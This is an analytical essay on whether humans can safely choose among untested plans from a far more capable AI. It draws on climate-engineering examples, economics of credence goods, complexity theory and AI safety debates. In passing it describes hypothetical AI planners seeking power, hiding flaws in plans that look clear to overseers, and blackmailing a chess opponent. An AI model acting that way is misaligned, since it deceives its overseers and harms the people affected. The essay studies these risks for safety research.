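# Choosing among plans from a superintelligence when only execution shows whether they work

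## Choosing a plan before any has been tried

When an AI system proposes plans and people choose which one to carry out, they have to judge the plans before seeing any of them work. This is hardly a problem for small decisions. A driver who picks a bad route from a navigation app loses ten minutes. The problem becomes serious when the project is very large, the AI is far more capable than the people judging its plans, and only carrying out a plan shows whether it works. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing harm, care about this case because leaving the decision to humans is one of the first safeguards people think of.

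The *planner* is the AI system that proposes plans, and a *candidate plan* is a proposal that nobody has carried out yet. The *overseer* is the person or body that decides which candidate, if any, goes ahead. *Execution* means carrying out a plan in the world, rather than simulating it or trying part of it, and the *outcome* is everything that follows, wanted or unwanted. A *check* is any assessment made before execution, such as a review by a panel of experts, a computer simulation or a score from another AI model. Checks are sometimes wrong, and a *false pass* is a bad plan that a check accepts.

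A forum user named Eli sketched a system for choosing among plans before executing any. Someone types in a goal in ordinary language, such as curing cancer without harming the biosphere. A parser turns the request into a precise specification and returns questions where the wording is unclear. A simulator then generates perhaps hundreds or perhaps millions of plans that reach the goal, each with a simulation of how it would play out, and a model of human preferences ranks them. An interface presents the best plans, explains each one, points out the consequences most likely to upset the user and provides a textbook where the plan rests on new science. Execution is an optional last step. Eli worried that people might choose a plan whose consequences all look good but which is morally catastrophic in a way that nobody recognised. The overseer also has to take a lot on trust, because the same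 machine produces the plans, the simulations, the ranking and the explanations.

### A thousand designs for a cooler planet

In a hypothetical case, a government wants to cool the climate by spreading particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, to reflect some sunlight back into space. It asks an AI system for designs and receives a thousand. Each specifies the material, altitude, latitudes, aircraft, tonnage per year, monitoring and a schedule for ending the program. The government can carry out only one. Running two at once would not help much, because both would act on the same stratosphere, making their effects hard to separate. The government's scientists can read the designs, run climate models on them and question the AI. They can also reject all thousand, but then the warming will continue.

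The number of plans on offer does not show how many of them are good. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, Wentworth complains that people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. He thinks that most plans for anything hard fail, and that most of those that would succeed do so by gathering power in ways hostile to human values.

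### What people can find out, and when

A design involves many claims, and the government's scientists can settle some of them much sooner than others. Economists similarly sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson 1974) restates a distinction Nelson drew in 1970 between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying, like the style of a dress, and experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only afterwards, like the taste of a brand of canned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni 1973) added credence goods, usually illustrated by repairs, where the buyer may not know even after the purchase whether he got what he needed.

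Nelson usually talks about qualities rather than whole products, which suits plans well because a single cooling design has qualities of every sort. Some of its claims are search claims, which people can check at a desk: whether the cost fits the budget, whether the aircraft exist and can reach the height, and whether the tonnage in the summary matches the tonnage in the flight schedule. These checks still take effort. Nelson noticed that shoppers pay to travel to the store before they can inspect anything, and that a seller can profit by exaggerating up to the cost of that trip. Checking a thousand long technical designs takes a lot of work, which can leave similar room for exaggeration.

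Experience claims include how far the surface cools once all the particles are in the atmosphere, whether the particles clump and fall out early, and whether neighbouring states put up with the plan. Models and small trials may give hints, but only carrying out the plan can fully settle these claims. Nelson's tuna shopper does best by trying a fixed number of brands and then staying with the best, and influences the seller mainly by choosing whether to buy again. A government that can carry out only one design can do neither.

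Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* also lists ordinary goods, such as petrol, whose characteristics everybody already knows. Much of what governments buy is close to this kind of good. Many road bridges built to the same standard design are still standing, and an engineer who approves a new one relies on them more than on his own calculations. Someone approving the first attempt to cool a planet would have no earlier attempts to rely on.

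Credence claims are hard to check even after a plan has been carried out. Suppose the government picks a design, temperatures fall by about the promised amount, and in the third year the rains fail across a farming region. It would be hard to tell whether the particles caused the drought, because droughts also occur naturally and there is no second Earth without particles to compare with. Statistics gathered over decades might narrow down the answer. It would be harder still to find out whether half the particles would have cooled the planet enough, or whether one of the other 999 designs would have spared the region.

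*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a garage customer in much the same position as the government. He can see afterwards whether the car runs, but if it does, he can't tell whether he got the right repair or a bigger one than he needed. If he asks for the old parts, he knows what the mechanic did and can't be billed for work that never happened, but some of the work may still have been unnecessary. Similarly, the government flies the aircraft itself, so it knows exactly what it did, but not how much of that it needed to do. The mechanic profits from the bigger repair. Whether an AI planner would have any similar motive is a separate question, but the government would lack the same knowledge even if the planner were perfectly honest.

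One might hope that practice would cure this, and for credence claims it seems not to. Dulleck and Kerschbamer pass on a survey by the Department of Transportation which estimated that more than half of auto repairs are unnecessary, in a market where customers return year after year. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. Medical families may differ from everyone else in other ways, so I'd hesitate

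 to put much weight on the surgery figure. It does fit the rest of their account, in which a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may have no credence problem at all. Knowledge moves claims from one group to another, and an overseer facing a planner far ahead of it is short of exactly that.

Even when a plan clearly fails, the failure may not show which part was at fault. A comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) restates his example of a company with 100 workers, each responsible for one part of a product. The product fails unless all 100 parts are right, and the project is an expensive one-off that can't be repeatedly tested end to end. One worker does his best to build a backup connector, but the product launches and fails. Even in hindsight, he doesn't know whether his connector was good, because tracing the fault would be a large and expensive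 project of its own.

The company has lost the whole project, and he has learned little about which part was faulty. Suppose each of the 100 workers gets their part right 99 times in 100, independently of the others. The product then works with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and fails with probability 63%. Before the launch, the chance that any particular part, such as the connector, is faulty is 1%. After the failure, it is 0.01 / 0.63, or about 1.6%.

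A success would be more informative, because if every part is necessary, then all 100 were right. But large plans contain many backups, and a successful run doesn't show whether the unused ones work.

If the cooling falls short, the cause could be the particle size, the nozzles, the flight schedule or the climate model behind the whole design. Before the government picks again from the remaining 999 plans, if it still can, it would want to know which of them share the fault.

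### Will it work, and do we want it?

A plan can achieve everything described in its summary and still be a bad choice. The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives a crude example in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and gets two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Both would end suffering or nearly end it, and any overseer could easily choose between them.

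Plans are hard to judge when the objectionable part is an easily overlooked detail. One cooling design meets its temperature target but shifts rain from one country to another. Another needs a fleet that only one air force can run, which gives that air force control over the world's temperature for fifty years. The scientists who check whether a design cools the planet could miss both problems even if they made no mistakes.

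Better forecasting shows whether a plan will work, but it only partly settles whether people want all the effects, because somebody still has to decide which effects to look for and how to weigh them. In an example from the discussion under Wentworth's post, an AI gives a buyer a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He can't check the proof because it has to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are correct. A government has the same difficulty with "a good climate", and it has to decide for millions of people who disagree with one another.

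Choosing a plan is easier when the stakes are obvious. People don't need a complete theory of value to reject a plan that would cause a famine, as long as someone thought to check whether it would.

### Machines that propose, people who decide

Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised an early form of the worry. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that humans can be free to criticise a machine and still do it too late, because they may understand how it performed a task only long after it has finished. He was extrapolating from modest machines, such as checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. His example was a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should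 have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's other example is closer to the government's problem. He thought learning machines might one day control the button in a nuclear war. Only a real war would truly test such a machine, but fighting enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

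If machines act too fast for their supervisors, one answer is to have them recommend actions instead of taking them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the risks of advanced AI. A forum post reprints the argument as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky used "agent" for a system that calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then executes it. A "tool", modelled on Google Maps, does the same calculation but then shows the user the action, its likely intermediate results, and other actions that also score well. Karnofsky thought a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because the step that presents the results isn't designed to maximise anything.

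He distinguished this from an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions or outputs plans and does not act itself. The discussions of oracles he knew, including a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, seemed to him to assume an agent locked in a box. The definition above is wider and includes his tool, however it works internally.

Karnofsky's proposal deals with Wiener's complaint about speed, because readers can take as long as they need to study a plan. But people who commented on Karnofsky's argument questioned whether readers could judge the plan. One imagined a tool that asks its user to press Enter for peace on earth. Two years later, the sun is shining and the only sound is crickets, apparently because no people are left. Another asked what the displayed forecast describes. It could describe what happens if humans carry out the plan, or what happens if the program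 prints it, which includes whatever people do after reading it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued earlier that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think about a hard question, a passage that Karnofsky found vague. In his more concrete 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky allowed that a planner of this kind might be the best design but denied that it was obviously safe. A planner can't score every possible action on a hard problem, so the plans it displays depend on which ones its search reaches easily, as well as on what the user wanted. The user may also be unable to evaluate those plans. Anyone can read a route on a map, but if the AI offers a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer, no human can confirm from its explanation that the protein will fold as claimed. A laboratory could make some of the protein and check, but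 the government can't run a test like that on a whole climate.

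## Is checking a plan easier than producing one?

People can often judge things they couldn't make. Someone who can't cook can tell that a soup is too salty. If the same is true of plans, the overseer may not need to be as capable as the planner, because recognising a good plan would be easier than finding one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development, and that people could therefore safely hand a lot of work to AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives roughly zero probability to Christiano being basically right. One reader who shares Christiano's outlook replied that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is *easy*, while Christiano's side claims that it is *easier* than producing.

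Both could be right. Suppose that finding a cooling design takes the equivalent of ten million hours of expert work, and checking it takes one percent of that. Checking one design would still take 100,000 hours, or about fifty people working for a year, and checking all thousand would take 50,000 people working for a year. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, sees the same problem in scientific publishing, where an AI system can write a paper in minutes but reviewers need hours to check it. He advises "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" and proposes automating the checking too.

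### Factoring, P and NP

The idea that checking is easier has a precise form in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems require. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes takes 24 attempts, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this.

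Theorists put a yes-or-no question in the class P if some algorithm can answer it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. They put it in NP if every "yes" has a short proof, called a *witness*, that an algorithm can check that quickly. In symbols, a question is in NP if there is a fast checking procedure V such that

the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a short w for which V(x, w) accepts.

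For the question "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the witness is 89, and V only has to divide 8,633 by 89 to check it. Every question in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can answer the question quickly can ignore the witness. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the reverse is false and some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

NP is defined to contain only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those questions are hard to solve. Wentworth pointed out that this is a weaker result than people assume, since it doesn't show that any particular real problem is easy to check.

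### Showing that a plan does no harm

The claim an overseer most wants to check is that a plan has no seriously harmful effects. Let H(x, e) mean that plan x causes serious harm in circumstances e. Then

- the plan is harmful in some circumstances if there is an e for which H(x, e) is true;
- the plan is safe if H(x, e) is false for every e.

If a simulator could compute H quickly, whether a plan is harmful would be an NP question, with a description of the bad circumstances as the witness. Whether a plan is safe would be a coNP question, meaning that "no" answers have short witnesses. Most theorists believe that some coNP questions have no short proofs for their "yes" answers.

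Suppose a cooling design depends on 60 uncertain conditions, each with two possible outcomes, such as whether a large volcano erupts or a particular monsoon comes late. There are 2^60 combinations, a little over 10^18. A simulator running a million of them per second would take about 36,500 years to test them all. If someone named one disastrous combination, the same simulator could confirm it in a millionth of a second.

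Some claims about every case can be proved without checking each one. For example, we can show that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 88 by showing that it equals 89 × 97 and that both of those are prime. Physics sometimes allows similar shortcuts. If all the particles fall out of the stratosphere within two years, they can't still be reflecting sunlight in year ten. But two bad harvests could still have lasting effects on a country's politics.

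Checking a plan is even harder when other people can react to it. One commenter on Wentworth's argument suggested that checking a plan for a hidden message resembles a coNP problem, while checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world is more like a problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about who can force a win in a game, where a good move must leave the player with a good answer to every reply.

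Checking a plan can take far less work than producing one and still be too much for a person. Suppose that each player in a chess game always has 30 legal moves, and someone claims that White can force checkmate in three. A simple search from scratch covers 30^5, or about 24 million, sequences of moves. If the person also supplies White's answer to each possible reply, a checker only has to follow Black's choices, which gives 30^2, or 900, sequences. For a forced mate in ten, the search covers about 10^28 sequences and the check covers about 20 trillion, which is still far too many for a person.

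All of this assumes that somebody can define H. Wentworth argued that most real problems are outside NP, and gave choosing the best fridge as an example. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objected that choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem at all. A computational problem has an exact statement, even if it is hard to solve. For example, counting all the ways to make a logical formula true may take impossibly long, but the procedure is easy to describe: try every assignment and count the ones that work. Nobody can write down even a slow procedure for scoring fridges by Wentworth's values. With a fast one, the problem would be trivial, since he could score every fridge and take the best.

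The objection is right about the terminology, but it implies that the overseer is in a worse position. Although more computing power helps with a well-defined problem, it doesn't help a government that can't define serious harm.

### Programs that halt and piles of sand

Wentworth's simplest counterexample comes from programming. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

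The two tasks aren't well matched, though, because the producer writes a single program of his choosing, while the checker must handle every program anyone could submit. Christiano compared the situation to a customer asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can easily make a twelve-inch pile. If he brings one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, measuring it takes special instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, and an overseer could reject any plan he can't follow.

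Google DeepMind (2025) similarly recommends that automated monitors reject an action or flag it for review when they are unsure whether it is safe. Such a rule works if the monitor or overseer knows when it is unsure. Wentworth replied that a planner working against the overseer would look for plans that seem clear but aren't, and asking it to try again gives it another chance to find one. Even an honest planner could produce a plan with a flaw in a part that everyone thought they understood.

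Rejecting unclear work also helps only if the producer has something clearer to offer. For example, anyone can make a number that is the product of exactly two primes by picking two primes and multiplying them. Checking a large one from the number alone means factoring it, which is hard. But the person who made it knows the two primes, and they make the check easy, so a customer should insist on getting them.

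A planner may have no such witness for the safety of its plan. It may have found the plan by a long search and judged it safe from patterns in millions of examples, as an experienced doctor can be right that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why. The overseer can demand reasons, but the reasons he gets may not be the ones that make the plan safe.

Another, more technical reply to Wentworth was that for any fixed yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than producing, as long as people are free to choose what counts as a proof. Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof whenever one exists. The new "proof" can then be a blank page, and the checker can run A and accept if A finds something, which takes no more work than producing did. The argument is valid and amounts to saying that P lies inside NP. But it is little help to an overseer, because the checker has to redo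 the planner's work, and a government that could do that and trust the result wouldn't have needed the planner.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling out all flaws

Christiano's other reply is more useful for choosing plans. He thinks checking is hard nearly always because an attacker can hide one flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. It may be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but if someone correctly points to one, others can usually confirm it quickly. So the overseer can have other AI systems look for flaws in a plan and then judge what they report.

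This relies on the same asymmetry as the simulator that could confirm one disastrous combination out of 10^18. One participant in the discussion objected that it doesn't establish what the overseer needs to know, which is that the plan has no serious flaws left. After each reported flaw is repaired, the search begins again. Repairs can also conflict. Using fewer particles might protect the rains in one region but miss the temperature target, though either problem would be easy to fix alone. When the critics finally report no flaws, how strongly that supports the plan depends on how well they can find the flaws that matter.

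Confirming a flaw in a plan can also be harder than confirming one in software. If a critic says a program has a security hole, she can demonstrate it by attacking a copy of the program. If she says a cooling design will make the particles clump, a laboratory may be able to test that. But if she says a neighbouring country will respond by shooting down the aircraft, her claim is a forecast about the same untried plan, and the overseer has no quick way to confirm it.

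Even in mathematics, experts can struggle to agree on whether an argument works. *How to check a proof* (2017) discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's very long claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Specialists met at Oxford in December 2015 to examine it. According to a news report, they understood it better afterwards but made no definite progress on verifying it, and nobody wants to spend years learning a proof that turns out to be invalid. In 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix pointed to a specific gap, and Mochizuki denied that it was a gap. This case is unusual, since most errors in mathematics are much easier to settle once found, but a plan from a system far more capable than its overseers might be unusual too.

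Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about how reliable the check has to be. Wentworth said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either. He added that people can delegate work as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

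That standard is reasonable for an employer with hundreds of contractors, because the employer can absorb some losses and stop hiring contractors who cheat. A government that can carry out only one cooling design cannot average its losses over many projects.

### Whether anyone would notice the counterexamples

Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that people find very hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that such cases would mostly go unnoticed, because an argument that is too hard for people to check is also hard to confirm as a counterexample. So the shortage of known examples is very weak evidence that few exist. If people noticed only one in a hundred, a hundred counterexamples would on average yield one known example.

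This can't be the whole answer, because it would protect Wentworth's view from almost any evidence. Christiano suggested looking at cases with known answers and seeing how the difficulty grows, for example whether there are flaws that take an expert one hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred. In software, people can settle a dispute by running the attack. Christiano had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody explained it.

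Wentworth cited the notorious unreliability of juries as indirect evidence for his view. It suggests that an ordinary person may be unable to tell who is right even after one lawyer exposes the error in another's case. Another commenter noted that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, and that Wentworth would need to show that they reach wrong verdicts given the arguments they heard, not just given the facts.

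The history of the four-colour theorem supports both men. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, even though the subject has exact rules and nobody was hiding the flaw. After Percy Heawood published the flaw in 1890, mathematicians could see that he was right. Confirming the flaw was far easier than finding it, as Christiano would expect. But this would not have helped people who had made an irreversible decision in 1885 that relied on the proof.

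Humans made the contest entries and Kempe's proof, so these examples give some idea of how the difficulty of checking grows up to the level of clever people. We can only guess how it grows beyond that level.

### What people check when they buy a chair

Wentworth supports his view with household examples. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or carpet, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

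Several readers answered that they can tell whether a chair is comfortable, a bottle is watertight or a grinder grinds pepper, but couldn't make any of these things. Another said that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features that he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth replied that over the years he had often sat with his chair, desk and screen badly placed, adjusted his posture without thinking, and noticed his sore neck only hours later. People can easily get someone else to supply the qualities they can check, but those don't include everything they care about. With a dangerous AI system, he thinks one necessary quality that nobody can check would be enough to prevent safe delegation.

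How well people choose household goods is weak evidence about how well they would choose plans. Buyers have little reason to check a chair carefully, because a bad one is rarely a disaster. But choosing well is also easier, because they can compare many chairs and replace one that hurts.

In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei places tasks on a scale by how hard they are to check relative to doing them. Sudoku puzzles are slow to solve but trivial to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. At the far end are claims like "eat only bison and broccoli", which take a moment to propose but would take years to test on a population. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable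 and easy to verify.

He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The cooling project does badly on nearly all of them:

| Wei's property | The choice of a cooling design |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Countries want different temperatures and different rainfall |
| Checking takes seconds | Some effects take years to appear |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Models can run in parallel, but there is only one stratosphere |
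| The check closely tracks real quality | Climate models leave out much of politics and some of the physics |
| Solutions are easy to rank | Easy for temperature alone, hard for all the effects together |

Wei also argues that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it. The government could similarly write down limits on rainfall changes and cost before it sees any design. This should help, although an answer key requires somebody to know the answer, and test cases catch only the failures their author thought of.

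One of Wei's examples is harder to verify than he suggests. He says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson who can see that the photos load can't verify that the site keeps his private messages private. This is close to Wentworth's case of the contractor who returns a large block of code that might have security holes.

If verifier's law holds, AI systems would improve fastest at tasks with good checks, and overseers would then be tempted to trust them with related tasks that have no good checks. A planner could have an excellent record on aircraft design and flight scheduling, where tests are quick, but no record of predicting whether neighbouring countries will tolerate the flights.

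### Yudkowsky's case that no powerful plan is checkable

Yudkowsky goes further than Wentworth. His 2022 list "AGI Ruin" gives reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In items 28 to 30, he argues that people can't safely use such a system by reading its plans and approving the good ones.

According to item 28, people can't check all the possibilities the system examines or see all the consequences of its outputs, because it is smarter than they are in the domain where they use it. The claim about possibilities is almost certainly true, but it matters less than it seems, because an overseer only has to judge the plan he is given. Someone can confirm a forced mate in three without knowing which other moves the chess program considered. The claim about consequences is more important, and item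 29 expands on it. An output has its effects through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand, so they can't tell whether the consequences will be good by inspecting the output.

This is true of human plans as well. Legislatures pass tax reforms without being able to foresee all their effects, and they sometimes choose well because most reforms resemble earlier ones and the next legislature can repeal them. Item 29 is much more worrying for a plan that has no precedent and cannot be reversed.

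Item 30 concerns what Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*, a task large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that if people can't already perform such an act, a plan for it must use things that the AI has worked out and people don't know, including at least the fact that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. People then can't predict all the results of the sequence from their own knowledge. An AI whose plans they could fully understand in advance would, he says, be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that no output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world.

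*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects eight team members' personal views on the whole list. Item 28 was among those they agreed with most. On item 29, one agreed strongly, because in many important domains people can't easily observe consequences or trace their causes. Another mostly agreed but thought people might be able to evaluate the reasoning behind an output instead. Item 30 was among the most controversial. One respondent rejected it, arguing that verification is easier than generation, and another rejected it because of the idea of a pivotal act. Eight people are a small sample, and the team noted that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied.

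### From "we couldn't have found it" to "we can't assess it"

Item 30 depends on a step that is false as a general rule. People regularly assess things they couldn't have found. Most mathematicians who can follow a famous proof would never have discovered it.

A plan can be easier to check than to produce when producing it takes a great deal of searching but no knowledge that people lack. For example, a flight schedule for 500 aircraft might have to satisfy 10,000 constraints on fuel, crew and weather. People might never find a schedule that works, because there are too many combinations to try. Once the planner has found one, clerks can check it against the constraints one at a time.

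When a plan does rest on new knowledge, the planner may be able to teach that knowledge. An example in item 36 of Yudkowsky's list seems to count against this. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know. But they could learn those laws, given time and a good teacher, and in the meantime they could build the air conditioner and feel the cold air.

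Yudkowsky himself allows something similar in the introduction to his list, on the MIRI site. He writes that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. So he thinks people can sometimes use ideas they couldn't have found in time. But the textbook's ideas would have been tested through a century of trial and error, and its readers would know that. An AI could write an equally clear book, but its readers would have no such history to rely on.

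Christiano's examples of easy checking also often involve things that already have a track record or can be tested. He says it's easier to verify a good computer chip than to build one, and finds this completely clear if people can run experiments on the chip. He thinks software is easier to check than to write if the reviewer can use it, read clear explanations and have the author write good tests. In machine learning, he says, judging a result takes more data than a paper usually contains, and replication can supply it. Physicists can see that general relativity is a good theory partly because they already have the observations it explains. The overseer has to choose among designs that nobody has built yet, and Christiano believes checking is easier for those too, but says he has less first-hand experience there.

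Item 30 also sets a very high bar by referring to *all* the results of a plan. An overseer needs good reason to think that none of the results will be terrible, but he doesn't need to foresee them all. A limit on what the plan can affect sometimes gives him that reason, as with particles that are certain to fall out within two years. This works best for plans with a short reach. Yudkowsky would answer that such a plan can't be a pivotal act.

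He may be right about that, but not everyone accepts that the world needs a pivotal act. Another respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks of misaligned AI, design better regulation or help people adopt stronger restrictions. People could assess a draft regulation roughly as they do now and amend it later. If measures like these are enough, people could still have many useful plans they can check, even if item 30 is true of pivotal acts.

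The cooling project falls somewhere between a draft regulation and a pivotal act. The government's scientists could check the flight schedule however clever the planner was. They could learn a new piece of particle chemistry and test some of it in a laboratory. They would have the most trouble with a design that depends on a regularity in the whole atmosphere that the planner inferred and nobody else has observed. They could tell the planner to use only mechanisms they already understand. Google DeepMind has a related aim for its training method MONA, which is meant to keep any long-term planning by AI systems understandable to humans. But this restriction might rule out the best design, and the government would have no easy way of finding out how much cooling it had given up.

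## How far a fallible check can narrow a large set

Any real check sometimes passes a bad plan. How much this matters depends on the *base rate*, the share of good plans among the candidates before anyone checks them. A mediocre check is good enough when half the candidates are good, but when only one in ten billion is good, nearly every plan that passes even an excellent check will be bad.

Wentworth expects good plans to be very rare. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he imagines someone asking an oracle for plans to cure cancer. He expects the few plans that work to involve seeking power, because power helps with almost any goal. He also expects most of them to do so in harmful ways, because human values take a great deal of information to specify.

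### Most plans, counted how?

One commenter on the dialogue pointed out that there are infinitely many possible plans unless we limit their complexity, so "most plans" has no definite meaning without a rule for weighting them, and such rules usually favour simple plans.

Another commenter noted that the answer depends on what the planner can output. If it can only specify a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, the mixture could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, but that would take an enormous number of coordinated parts. Mixtures that just kill the cancer, perhaps along with the patient, would be much more common. If the planner instead writes a computer program to run on a server, the program needs a lot of influence over the world before it can treat anyone, and gaining even more is only a small further step.

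The cooling designs are somewhere in between. A planner that chooses only a material, an altitude and a tonnage has little opportunity to seize power. It has more if it also specifies the aircraft and the monitoring, because those choices affect who controls the program.

A planner also doesn't pick its plans at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, describes an argument that creationists often use. They count the possible states of something in biology, such as the amino acids in a protein, argue that only a tiny fraction function, and conclude that nobody could find a working one at random. Gyges notes that people sometimes argue the same way about AI. The conclusion may be true of random search but irrelevant to other kinds. For example, 26 letters and a space can form about 10^143 strings of 100 characters, nearly all of them gibberish, but language models easily write readable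 sentences. An overseer needs to know what share of the plans this planner would offer are good. That share could be far higher than the share among all possible plans, unless the planner is working against the overseer.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose debate with Yudkowsky prompted the dialogue, objected that nothing in Wentworth's argument is specific to cancer. The argument keeps the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", but chess programs beat grandmasters without taking over anything. Ngo listed nine tasks ranging from chess to taking over the galaxy, with solving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics) and founding a billion-dollar company in between. He was willing to concede the argument for taking over the galaxy, but asked what makes curing cancer more like that than like chess.

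Several people replied that a chess program is safe because it can only output legal moves and programmers can say exactly what winning means. A planner that knew about the outside world might find a surer way to win. One commenter imagined it telling the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that the grandmaster realises someone knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful system would be dangerous whatever the task, but he was asking about the first AI that can do something useful, which might be much better at science than at seizing power.

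Another commenter guessed that a task is safe to the extent that it is easy and isolated from the real world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at one particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. One defender of the argument conceded that nobody knows the threshold.

I think Ngo's objection refutes the claim that good plans must be rare for every hard task, but it doesn't show that they are common for any particular one. Cooling the planet is hard and about as entangled with the real world as a project can be. That is a reason to worry that good plans for it are rare, but we can't get a base rate from it. The best we can do is work out the results for several different base rates.

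### What it means for a plan to pass

Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is good, and that a check passes 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a plan is good once it has passed:

P(good | pass) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

So a plan that passes has only a 0.9% chance of being good. Out of a million plans, 100 are good and 999,900 are bad. The check passes 90 of the good plans and about 10,000 of the bad ones. It is right about 99% of the time, but there are so many bad plans that those that pass outnumber the good ones that pass by more than a hundred to one.

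A second check with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that a bad plan that passed the first check is no more likely than other bad plans to pass the second. The two checks then leave 81 good plans and about 100 bad ones, so a plan that passes both has a 45% chance of being good. A third independent check leaves about 73 good plans and one bad one, which raises the chance to 99%.

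But suppose that half the bad plans that pass the first check also pass the second. Then 81 good plans and about 5,000 bad ones are left, so a plan that passes both has only a 1.6% chance of being good. Each check still has the same error rates as before when people test it on its own with fresh plans. The table uses these rates throughout.

| Base rate | After one check | After two independent checks | After three independent checks | After two checks, if half the first one's false passes also pass the second |
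|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98.8% | 99.99% | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% | 99% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000009% | 0.00008% | 0.007% | 0.000002% |

The government has only a thousand designs. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being good, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is, in which case no amount of checking would find a good one. Three independent checks would then usually reject every design, correctly, but the government might wrongly conclude that its checks were too strict.

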